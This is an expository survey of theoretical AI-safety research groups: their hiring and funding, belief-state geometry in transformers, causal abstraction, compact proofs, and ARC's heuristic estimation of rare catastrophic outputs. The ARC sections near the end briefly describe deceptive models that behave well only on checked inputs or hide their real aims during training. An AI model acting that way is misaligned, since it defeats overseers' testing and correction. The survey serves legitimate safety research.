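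Resolution acknowledges that it may harm this group by hiring experienced researchers, as well as by turning them away. The field has too few people who can lead new teams, and some of those Resolution is hiring might have led one and taken on juniors. Resolution has asked for ideas about postdoc-like positions elsewhere, and may use its regranting budget to support other groups. There are also exceptions within Resolution. Gillen's team plans to take interns and junior researchers later on, and MATS has mentor profiles for *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a co-founder of Resolution, and *David Demitri Africa*, a scientist there. None of this commits Resolution to a specific number of junior posts, and mentoring a trainee for a few months costs less than employing one.

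Timaeus's hiring policy fits its bet on automation. By spring 2026 its AI assistants were already doing calculations, running experiments and writing code, and the slow part was checking their work. Timaeus compared this to supervising graduate students, and favoured applicants who had experience doing so. An organisation that gets its calculations from AI has more use for a professor who can spot wrong answers than for a human assistant who does calculations.

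In an interview with Reed (2026), Irving argued for automating theory in particular because AI models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical checks and verify proofs. An automated experimenter can improve a score without learning anything, whereas a false theorem has a counterexample that someone may find. Resolution wants to use theory and experiment together, so that an idea has to pass both. It doesn't consider proofs sufficient, because they will be about simplified models of training.

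But much of the research comes before there is anything to prove. Resolution concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems don't yet have the judgment of the best human researchers. Mistakes will be hard to catch in projects that rely on that judgment. This is a particular problem for agent foundations, where finding the right definition often takes most of the effort, and Gillen isn't sure how much AI will help his team. Resolution isn't confident that automation will succeed in time.

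People acquire that judgment through long experience and intensive mentorship, according to Resolution's announcement, but Resolution also declined in it to provide much mentorship. Whether this is short-sighted depends mostly on how soon superintelligence arrives. Irving expects it in two or three years, and a student who started a PhD now would finish too late to help. But he also allows that it could take 10 to 20 years. In that case, the field will need people in the 2030s who can judge whether a definition is good, and someone will have to train them.

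## Computational mechanics and the work of Simplex

Computational mechanics is a branch of physics that studies what information an optimal predictor of a random process must store. Physicists developed it to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, and like singular learning theory, it was only later applied to neural networks. Simplex, a research organisation founded by a neuroscientist and a physicist, uses it to work out what a network's activations should look like before examining them. Most interpretability researchers look for a pattern first and then try to explain it.

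### Beliefs about a hidden state

A hidden Markov model generates a sequence of symbols by moving at random between hidden states. The probabilities of the next move and symbol depend only on the current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states, so she can at best infer a probability distribution over the hidden states given the symbols seen so far, called a belief state.

Each symbol x has a matrix T(x). The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, moves to state j and emits x. If the observer's belief is the row of probabilities η, then after seeing x she multiplies it by T(x) and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

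η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

This is Bayes's theorem, and the sum is the probability that she gave to x before seeing it.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a process called Mess3, which has three states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. The state it arrives in then emits its own symbol (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075. The first entry of T(A) is therefore 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. The matrices for A and B are:

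| From state | T(A): to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | T(B): to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 |
| 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 | 0.765 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 |

An observer starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first symbol is A, multiplying by T(A) gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025). Dividing by the sum of these numbers, 1/3, gives her new belief, (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next symbol is B, multiplying by T(B) gives (0.0579, 0.0967, 0.0085), and dividing by the sum, 0.163, gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). She now favours state 2, but not by much, because the process rarely changes state and the B could have come from state 1. If she had seen B and then A, the first two probabilities would be swapped.

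Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about a different state. (In general this shape is called a simplex, hence the organisation's name.) Seeing an A moves every point in the triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle near corner 1, with about 35% of the original area. B and C do the same near the other corners. The three small triangles overlap a little along the sides but leave a gap in the middle, because the state matching the latest symbol always ends up with probability at least 0.37.

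The next symbol applies the same three maps to the result. Each small triangle then contains a shrunken copy of the whole pattern, including the gap, and the symbol after that puts copies inside the copies. Repeating this produces a fractal. A process with only three hidden states thus leads to an unlimited number of belief states. This is why prediction is generally harder than generation, since even someone who knows exactly how Mess3 works still has to work out which hidden state it is in.

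### What the transformer learned

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences of Mess3 symbols. It had four layers, 64 numbers per position in its residual stream and a context of ten symbols. Its training data contained only the symbols, with no states, matrices or beliefs. They then ran every possible sequence through it, worked out the correct belief for each one, and used linear regression to find the matrix W and offset c that brought Wa + c as close as possible to the belief, where a is the list of 64 activations. Plotting the results for the final layer produced the fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so a typical probability was off by about 0.02.

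A regression with 64 activations to combine can appear to fit many things, so they ran several controls. When they fitted the regression to a random 20% of the data, it worked nearly as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, which kept the fractal as a target but removed its connection to the inputs, the regression mapped everything to the middle of the triangle. The fractal was also missing at the start of training and appeared gradually.

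A weakness of Mess3 as a test is that different beliefs about it always give different probabilities for the next symbol, which the network has to compute anyway. In a simpler process from the same paper, different beliefs can give the same probabilities. The process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, and the observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. If she sees 01, she can be sure that the random bit is next. If she sees 10, either the 1 was the fixed one and a 0 is coming, or the 1 was the random bit and another 1 is coming. Both beliefs give a 50% chance of a 0. But if a 0 does come, the symbol after it is certainly 0 in the first case and certainly 1 in the second. A predictor that had merged the two beliefs because they agreed about the next symbol could not tell which of these would follow.

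An existing theorem shows that a network that carries a running memory from step to step must keep such beliefs distinct to make the best possible predictions. A transformer can reread all the earlier symbols, so the theorem doesn't directly apply, and Shai and colleagues tested the same claim about transformers as a hypothesis. They used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which agree about the next symbol. The distances between beliefs in the network matched the distances between the true beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). No single layer held all the information, so the regression succeeded only when it could use the activations of every layer at once.

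So the network kept more information than it needed to predict the next symbol. Linear regression could recover this information, which is a separate finding that the theory doesn't guarantee. Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues showed that their network represents the beliefs, but they didn't test whether it updates them by anything like the matrix rule.

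### How attention builds a belief

The update rule is hard for a transformer to follow because the rule processes symbols one at a time, while attention processes them all at once. An attention head adds up contributions from earlier positions, and each contribution can depend only on what is at that position. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) asked what the best belief would be under this restriction. Their answer starts with the belief held before any symbols are seen, then adds the change that each symbol in the context would have caused if it had been the only one seen.

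The influence of an old symbol fades as the hidden state changes. In Mess3, if x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, a symbol's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3x at each step, because 1 − 3x is an eigenvalue of the transition matrix. With x = 0.15, symbols one, two and three steps back should count 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17 times as much as the current one. Piotrowski and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this version of Mess3 and found that its attention weights decayed in almost exactly this way, whatever the symbols were.

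The more surprising prediction is that a transformer needs two attention heads when x is above 1/3, where 1 − 3x is negative. The process then leaves its state so often that an A one step ago is evidence against state 1 now, while an A two steps ago is weak evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't represent this alternation. A transformer with one head learned an incomplete version of the geometry and predicted worse. With two heads, one supplied the positive contributions and the other the negative ones. Interpretability researchers often report that heads specialise, but here the theory predicted their roles in advance.

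A sum of separate changes isn't a real belief, because it can give a state a "probability" above 1. In the worked example, four As in a row are enough to do this for state 1. Piotrowski and colleagues found the predicted, incorrect kind of fractal straight after the attention step. The next part of the layer then bent it into the correct one, in a way they haven't fully described. Their prediction for the first fractal was good only when a state emitted its own symbol with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.6. It got gradually worse outside that range, and the original Mess3 experiment used 0.85.

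### Mixtures, quantum processes and separate parts

The attention work was one of three projects in Simplex's July 2025 progress report. Another concerns in-context learning, in which a model gets better at a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. Training text comes from many sources, so a good predictor has to infer both which source it is reading and what state that source is in.

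Simplex illustrated this with 29 coins whose chances of heads run from 1/30 to 29/30. Suppose a predictor has these 29 probabilities but no information about which coin is being tossed, and the coin is fair. Before the first toss it gives heads a probability of 0.5, so its average loss is 1 bit, the least possible for a fair coin. If the first toss is heads, coins biased towards heads become more likely, and the predicted probability of another head rises to 0.656. The average loss on the second toss is then 1.07 bits. The loss later falls again, but the temporary rise is larger and lasts longer when there are more coins. Simplex trained networks on such mixtures and found the same rise and fall. This trivial example shows that a model's behaviour on one task can depend on all the other tasks in its training data.

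Simplex also argued that this explains induction heads, because copying what followed last time is a good way to adapt to an unknown source. The evidence was preliminary. Recurrent networks, which have no attention heads, improved suddenly in a similar way, so they can't have learned literal induction heads.

The third project studied sequences that an ordinary hidden Markov model, whose hidden states are mutually exclusive, would need infinitely many states to generate. A short list of numbers, updated by the same multiply-and-normalise rule, can sometimes generate such sequences exactly if the numbers need not be probabilities. In one of Simplex's examples the list describes a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, and in another it corresponds to no known physical system. Neural networks trained on these sequences learned the short list. They ran on ordinary computers, and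 the project does not claim that neural networks are quantum computers. Interpretability researchers who assume that activations must encode ordinary probabilities would look for the wrong shape.

Size is a greater obstacle. Shai and colleagues argued in 2024 that a perfect predictor needs about as many dimensions in its residual stream as the process has hidden states, and natural language or even a board game would have far too many. Simplex's most recent answer is that networks divide the world into parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes side by side and combined their outputs into one of 432 symbols, with no sign to the network that each symbol had five components. The combined process has 3⁵ = 243 hidden dimensions, or 242 once the probabilities are required to add up to 1. But if the five processes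 are independent, an observer can track each one separately with two numbers, or ten in all.

During training, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations fell to about ten, whereas a network that tracked the combined process would have needed 135. Larger networks, which had room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results. When Shai and colleagues added dependencies between the processes, so that tracking them separately lost information, networks still learned to track them separately first and added dimensions later.

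Physicists will recognize this as the distinction between product states and entangled ones. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) proves a related result for two agents that respond to each other: if an observer's beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent. But all of these processes were built out of parts, and nobody knows how far the hidden states behind ordinary text separate in the same way.

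### From toy processes to language models

The work described so far used small networks trained from scratch on artificial symbols. The evidence on large language models is newer, and most of it also concerns artificial processes. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), researchers gave already-trained models sequences from a three-state hidden Markov model and could read the correct beliefs from the residual stream with a linear map. When they replaced those activations with the activations for a different belief, the model's output changed accordingly. The 2024 experiment lacked this kind of causal evidence. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) also reports the geometry and causal effects in open-source models when a new process appears in their prompt.

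These results show that large models can track a hidden state when given a sequence that has one, but not that the same geometry appears when they read ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) comes closer to testing this. A hidden process with eight states steered a teacher model as it wrote, and the resulting text looked natural. A student model's activations contained a noisy version of the correct belief about the hidden state, though the student had no access to the teacher. But a control model that had seen the eight states just as often, without being able to learn how one led to another, had an R² only about 0.08 lower. So most of the fit probably came from recognising the kind of text, which many other theories would also predict.

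In ordinary text no one knows the true hidden states, or even how many there are, so researchers can't compute the right beliefs and run a regression. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for the shapes instead. He took the 16,384 features that an SAE found in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, and grouped those whose directions lay close to a common low-dimensional space. He then tried to fit a triangle or a larger simplex to each group's activity. On a toy network whose five hidden processes he knew, this procedure recovered all of them, with an average R² of 0.61. In Gemma it produced 13 promising groups.

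A group of features can fill out a triangle without representing a belief, because each feature might just respond to its own region. Levinson reasoned that if a triangle does represent a belief, a point's position between the corners should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed this test, either near the corners or in the interior. He also grouped features at random and tested the three groups that passed the same geometric screening. According to his results, none of the three passed the prediction test, although a caption in the paper lists one that did.

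Five of the 13 real groups passed and none of the three random groups did, but three random groups are too few for this to be strong evidence. If five of the 16 groups had passed for reasons unrelated to belief, there would still have been about a 29% chance that all five were real ones. The random groups that survived were also mostly larger than the real ones. Levinson reports tiny p-values for individual groups, but these come from comparing predictions of 50 tokens within one group, so they don't fix the shortage of controls.

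The group with the best overall evidence seems to concern grammatical person, with corners for first, second and third person. When Levinson pushed the model's activations towards a corner, another language model judged that the text had changed as intended 42% of the time, the highest score of any group. But one of the random groups scored 36%, and the judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text. Levinson couldn't convincingly label the group that did best on the prediction test. He calls the findings preliminary and thinks confirming them would take datasets of natural text in which the hidden variable is known.

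### Working at Simplex

Both founders came from outside machine learning. Adam Shai has a PhD from Caltech and spent more than a decade in neuroscience, most recently at Stanford, according to his MATS profile. He told Mahalingam (2025), in *Understanding intelligence*, that he was training rats and recording their neural activity when ChatGPT came out, and that his intuitions about intelligence were useless for explaining ChatGPT. Paul Riechers has a PhD in theoretical physics from the University of California, Davis, and was a research fellow in Singapore for five years, according to MATS. He had worked on information in quantum mechanics and thermodynamics, and had paid little attention to neural networks because they seemed unprincipled to him.

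Their first work drew on fellowships and training programmes, including PIBBSS and MATS. Piotrowski and colleagues thanked both for financial support, along with FAR Labs, Open Philanthropy, the Astera Institute and an institute that Riechers had co-founded. Simplex has since come to depend mainly on Astera, a private foundation in Emeryville, California. In August 2025 Mahalingam, writing for Astera, described Simplex as a grantee. By March 2026 the jobs Simplex advertised were with Astera itself, and its team led the safety part of Astera's programme on neuroscience and AI.

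Astera has an endowment of more than $3 billion, according to Simplex's *Senior Research Scientist* (2026) advertisement, so it could pay a small team indefinitely without raising any money. On its *ai safety* page, Astera describes Simplex as its largest effort to make AI safer through a better understanding of intelligence. Timaeus's contractors lived on six-month grants, which nobody at Simplex has to do. But Astera is now both the employer and the main funder, and there is no obvious replacement if it loses interest.

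Simplex describes itself as a small team and doesn't publish a headcount. Seven of the nine researchers on the February 2026 paper about separate parts listed Simplex at Astera as their affiliation, so it had about seven people or more then. It may have had others who didn't work on that paper, and it also has a team in London. One job board lists 57 employees, but that figure covers all of Astera. Simplex also supports some people it doesn't employ. Levinson, for example, is an independent researcher who received a scholarship and computing resources from Simplex.

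In 2026 Simplex was advertising for researchers at two levels, both in person in Emeryville. The salary range was $140,000 to $200,000 in Simplex's *Research Scientist* advertisement and $180,000 to $400,000 in Astera's *Senior Research Scientist* listing, which was for someone who would choose research directions and guide junior colleagues. The lower range is similar to what Timaeus paid before the merger.

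Simplex's job descriptions are much friendlier to physicists than those of Anthropic, OpenAI or Goodfire. Simplex lists physics and mathematics as suitable degrees, asks for "rigorous mathematics", and says that applicants don't need to know all the fields it draws on already. It encourages people with unconventional backgrounds to apply. But it also prefers applicants with extensive machine learning experience and some interpretability experience. It wants people who are comfortable with both theory and coding and, unlike Timaeus, it didn't advertise a post for a pure theorist.

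A physicist who works on stochastic processes or quantum information could do much of the theory at Simplex without retraining, and could derive a belief geometry in her first week. The analysis of attention uses the same mathematics as work on the eigenvalues of hidden Markov models that Riechers published with the physicist James Crutchfield in 2018, and Mess3 comes from a 2017 physics paper. A laser physicist would have to learn computational mechanics from the beginning, though she would find the linear algebra easy.

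She would need other people, or new skills, for the rest. Piotrowski, then at MATS, discovered how the attention heads worked and ran most of the experiments, while Riechers developed the theory with him and Shai. The experiments were small enough for a physicist who can program to learn to run them fairly quickly. By contrast, Levinson's project, which searched for beliefs in large models, used SAEs, clustering, a second neural network to fit the simplices, and two other language models to label and judge the results, and very little of that is physics. Simplex lists this search first among its current projects, so a new recruit is likely to spend much of her time on it. The same list includes a team whose whole job is to find where the theory fails, which might suit a sceptical physicist better.

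## Formal theories of what counts as an explanation of a network

A researcher who finds a triangle in a network's activations may not have explained the network, and it can be hard to tell. For example, two groups of researchers gave conflicting accounts of the same kind of small network, which combines reorderings of five objects, and much of the evidence fitted both. Several research programmes therefore try to define a good explanation precisely enough for an experiment or a calculation to settle such disputes. Like agent foundations, this work requires people who can turn a vague idea into a definition.

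### When a network implements an algorithm

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction, which defines an explanation by the effects of intervening on the network. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate quantities, along with an alignment map that locates each quantity in the activations. Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by computing S = a + b, then S + c. She runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and records the activations that supposedly hold S, which is 9. Then she runs it on 1, 2 and 3, replacing the same activations with the recorded ones. If she is right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12, although neither set of inputs sums to 12. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if the two give the same output after every such swap.

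The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the alignment map can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a powerful enough map can match any network to any algorithm, which makes the definition trivial.

For example, suppose a network has to determine whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s. Its first layer copies the bits, and later layers compute the answer. A researcher claims that the first layer computes P, which is 1 if the first two bits differ, and that the rest of the network compares P with the third bit. The claim is false, but she can relabel the first layer's eight possible states by P, the second bit and the third bit. This loses no information, because P and the second bit determine the first bit. On the input 1, 0, 1, P is 1. If she sets P to 0 and leaves the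 other two labels alone, the stored bits become 0, 0, 1 and the network outputs "odd", which matches her algorithm. Every other change to the labels also gives a matching output. A rival who claims that the network starts by comparing the last two bits can pass the same test with a different relabelling. In both cases, the relabelling itself computes the comparison that the researcher attributes to the first layer.

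Most interpretability researchers use only linear maps, which would rule out this trick. A linear function that is 0 when both bits are 0, and 1 when only one of them is 1, has to be 2 when both are, so it can't be P. But the restriction makes sense only if networks store information linearly, and it can also reject a correct account. For example, in modular addition, no linear map recovers a number from the coordinates of the point that represents it on a single circle. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity without this restriction. Their theorem means that the conclusions of experiments with linear maps depend on an assumption about how networks encode information, which needs its own evidence, but it doesn't discredit the experiments.

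This criticism came from academic machine learning. Sutter and his co-authors work at ETH Zurich and EPFL, two Swiss universities.

### What a network could be computing

Researchers can support an assumption about encoding by working out which encodings would let a network compute efficiently. The pentagon network only stored features and recovered them, but Elhage and colleagues also trained a toy network to compute the absolute values of features in superposition. In 2024 Kaarel Hänni and colleagues developed mathematical models of this kind of computation.

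Suppose a network must compute, for every pair among 1,000 features, whether both are present. A single neuron can do this for one pair by adding the two features, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU, but covering every pair this way would take 499,500 neurons. The network can instead use 10,000 neurons, each of which adds up a random tenth of the features, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. About 100 of these neurons will include both members of any given pair, and the average of their outputs indicates whether both are present. The average is 1 if the two members are the only features present, and 0 if one member is the only feature present. If one member is present along with an unrelated feature, the average is about 0.1, because only about a tenth of the 100 neurons include the unrelated feature.

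The interference grows with the number of features present. With 11 present, the readout for a pair with only one of its features present is about 1.0, the same as for a pair with both features present and no others, so a fixed threshold no longer works. Computing in superposition therefore depends on sparse features, just as storage does. It also makes the network hard to interpret, because each neuron contributes to nearly 5,000 pairs and none is responsible for any particular pair. A researcher who examined neurons individually would miss the scheme. The construction shows that a network could compute this way, but not whether training would produce one that does.

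Other theorists have looked for a program's structure in the shape of the loss. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) treats programs as singularities, the degenerate points that singular learning theory studies. It also shows that a program's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest code that produces it, bounds its learning coefficient λ. Daniel Murfet and William Troiani continued in this direction in *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which connects singular learning theory with logic. Its references range from linear logic to circuits made of unreliable gates.

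Unreliable parts are a convenient way to see why a program's inner workings might affect λ. Suppose two programs each pass on a single bit. The first sends it through three relays in a row. The second sends it through three relays side by side and takes a majority vote. If relay i flips the bit with a small probability wᵢ, the chance of a wrong answer is about

w₁ + w₂ + w₃ for the first program, and w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₂w₃ for the second,

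because two relays have to fail before the vote goes wrong. For small errors, the loss is about equal to this chance. The volume of settings with a loss below ε shrinks like ε³ for the first program and like ε^(3/2) for the second, so λ is 3 for one and 3/2 for the other. Both programs compute the same function with the same number of parameters, yet a Bayesian learner would prefer the vote. Nobody could tell the two apart by testing them with working relays, so λ can carry information about mechanism that outputs don't.

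The 2021 bound doesn't fully answer Joar Skalse's criticism of singular learning theory. It means that a short program can't have a very large λ, but Skalse wanted a reason to think that a low λ implies a simple function. A learner with limited data can also get stuck on a wrong program whose λ is low enough to make up for its errors. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* calls these "siren minima". Resolution now employs both Hänni and Murfet.

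### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Compact proofs are a harder test because the researcher has to turn her explanation into a program that takes the network's parameters and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends grading any mechanistic explanation this way, however the researcher arrived at it. A good explanation should give a bound close to the network's real accuracy, and the proof should take little computation.

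Jason Gross and colleagues introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of K numbers. A network that picks the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63 illustrates the trade-off between length and tightness. It has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and running it on all of them gives its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works.

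Suppose a researcher thinks that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it. She could compare numbers two at a time and assume the worst about how the others interfere, which takes only 4,096 comparisons. This might prove that the network is right whenever the largest number exceeds the others by at least 5. That covers 75% of inputs, so she can guarantee only 75% accuracy, even if the network never makes a mistake. A longer proof that tracks more detail might reduce the margin to 2 and raise the guarantee to 91%.

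Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a network's mechanism makes proofs shorter. They also found that the tightness of a guarantee could be used to grade the explanation behind it. In the dispute over group multiplication, this method later distinguished between two explanations that the earlier experiments had not separated.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Every explanation leaves out small effects that seem to be noise, and a proof has to assume that they all push in the worst direction. A hundred effects of size 0.1 could add up to 10, but if their signs are unrelated, the total is usually about 1. A network that can tolerate an error of 1 may therefore get no guarantee, and the problem gets worse with every layer. Even for one-layer transformers with only attention, Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten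 one part of the proof much. They suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones about the typical case.

Work on compact proofs has created few salaried jobs. Most of the researchers who applied them to group multiplication were independent, though the fourth research programme has since hired the lead author, Wilson Wu.

### The presumption of independence

That programme belongs to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, and concerns heuristic arguments. These are estimates derived from a system's structure under explicit default assumptions, so they are weaker than proofs and open to revision. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, pointed out that mathematicians often have good reasons to believe something long before anyone proves it, and that many of these reasons rely on one default. If you know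 the averages of X and Y but nothing about how they are related, assume that

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y],

where E means the average. If you later notice a connection, change the estimate.

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for x up to a million would give about 6,250 pairs, but there are 8,169.

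The estimate is too low because the two events are related. If x is odd then so is x + 2, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. The chance that 3 divides neither number is 1/3, but it would be 4/9 if the events were independent, so this correction multiplies the estimate by 3/4. Together with similar corrections for 5, 7 and all later primes, these raise the estimate by about 32%, to roughly 8,250, which is within about 1% of the true count. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but few people who have seen this calculation would expect the claim to be false.

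The same reasoning also predicts, with probability 1, that x and x + 1 are both prime for infinitely many x. This is false because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, which leaves 2 and 3 as the only pair. The probability accounts for chance but not for a connection that the reasoner has overlooked.

Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, it doesn't need a valid proof to give an answer. They listed six conditions it should meet. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, a proof that X is never negative should rule out a negative estimate, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate.

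Plausible rules easily fail these conditions. One such rule is to guess the midpoint of whatever range someone has proved. Let A and B each be either 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The rule then guesses 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these four is 1 and the rest are 0, so the guesses should add up to 1, but they add up to 2. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions. They left out a seventh, that every new argument should improve the estimate, because they thought valid arguments could sometimes make an estimate worse.

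### Outputs too rare to sample

Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one prompt in a hundred million. A company that tests it on a million prompts will almost certainly miss this behavior, and users will then send the model many more prompts than that. ARC wants to estimate such probabilities without having to observe the event, a problem it calls low-probability estimation.

Gabriel Wu, a former ARC intern, and Hilton tried this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), using three transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, and asked how often the model's top prediction would be a particular token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and used more than four billion samples to find the true values. Each method then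 had to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model.

In importance sampling, researchers search for inputs that make the token likely, then correct for the bias this introduces. The other approach is activation extrapolation. One such method, based on the presumption of independence, splits each of the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to contain events that never occurred in the real samples.

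Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because it can work without anyone finding an input that triggers the behaviour. If researchers can find such inputs, they can train the model on them, which is standard practice.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the extrapolation method can go wrong because uncorrelated quantities need not be independent. For instance, let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². The two are uncorrelated, but treating them as independent gives a probability of 2/9 to the impossible case where X = 0 and Y = 1. Such errors matter most for rare events, because the true probability may be tiny.

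### Competing with sampling

For its first few years, ARC had no clear standard for judging whether a heuristic estimate was good enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains the standard it settled on in 2025, which is that an estimate based on a network's structure should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computing.

Knowing the structure behind a rare event can sometimes greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate its probability. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. With random sampling, it would take about 10¹⁸ runs to observe the catastrophe once. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

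ARC conjectures, roughly, that every type of network has an estimator that can do at least as well as sampling for any setting of the parameters, given a suitable explanation not much longer than the parameters themselves. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. In an early version, the explanation could simply state the answer, so ARC now requires the estimator to do well on questions drawn at random from a large family.

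The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it can't rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs and returns 1 on all hundred that someone has tried. A sampler would estimate that the average output is about 1. A mechanistic estimator whose only other information suggests an average of 0 would estimate 100/2ⁿ, because the tests change its estimate only for those hundred inputs. This restriction matters because a deceptive model might behave well on exactly the inputs that people check.

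ARC expects such an explanation to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible to people, since only the estimator has to use it. ARC also plans to build the explanation while the network trains, because a finished network might be impossible to explain. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code except how it behaves, and the same could be true of a trained network.

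The best results so far are for networks with random parameters. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix and applying a function such as ReLU, with inputs drawn from a normal distribution. The average output of a single neuron is easy to calculate. If its input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling, with a typical error of 0.01, would take about 3,400 samples.

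Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu and colleagues describe these inputs with cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. They compute each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, using a sum over diagrams to handle each ReLU, without running any samples through the network.

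In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the cumulant-tracking methods had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the version that tracked the most cumulants was less accurate than sampling. The theory predicts that wider networks would restore the advantage, but nobody knows whether any such method can match sampling in very deep networks.

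The method did especially well on rare events. Using as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with an error below 30%. Sampling with the same compute would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

However, the method has good guarantees only for random networks, which do nothing useful. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect that partly trained networks contain structure that the method ignores.

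In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC researcher Mike Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which structure matters, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". He also has no clear definition of "mechanistic". One of ARC's older hopes was to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but he can't say how this would work and doubts that his colleagues can either.

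Paul Christiano, who has come back to ARC as executive director, divides the programme into two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was, so that something like gradient descent could do both. He gives the second less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach fails, ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

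Christiano argues that a 10% chance may be worth taking if few other plans would survive the failure of current methods. But outsiders have reasonable doubts about the second bet. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher worries about models that hide their real aims during training. These aims don't affect the model's performance, so an explanation of that performance could leave them out, along with countless other details that don't affect it. ARC would need a method that reliably kept the hidden aims and dropped the other details. Someone who had since returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the answers were now much clearer, though not necessarily more comforting. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* liked the ideas but wanted ARC to use them to improve other people's interpretability work instead of aiming for a universal theory. ARC replied that this was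 probably the best critique of its research so far.

### Whom ARC hires

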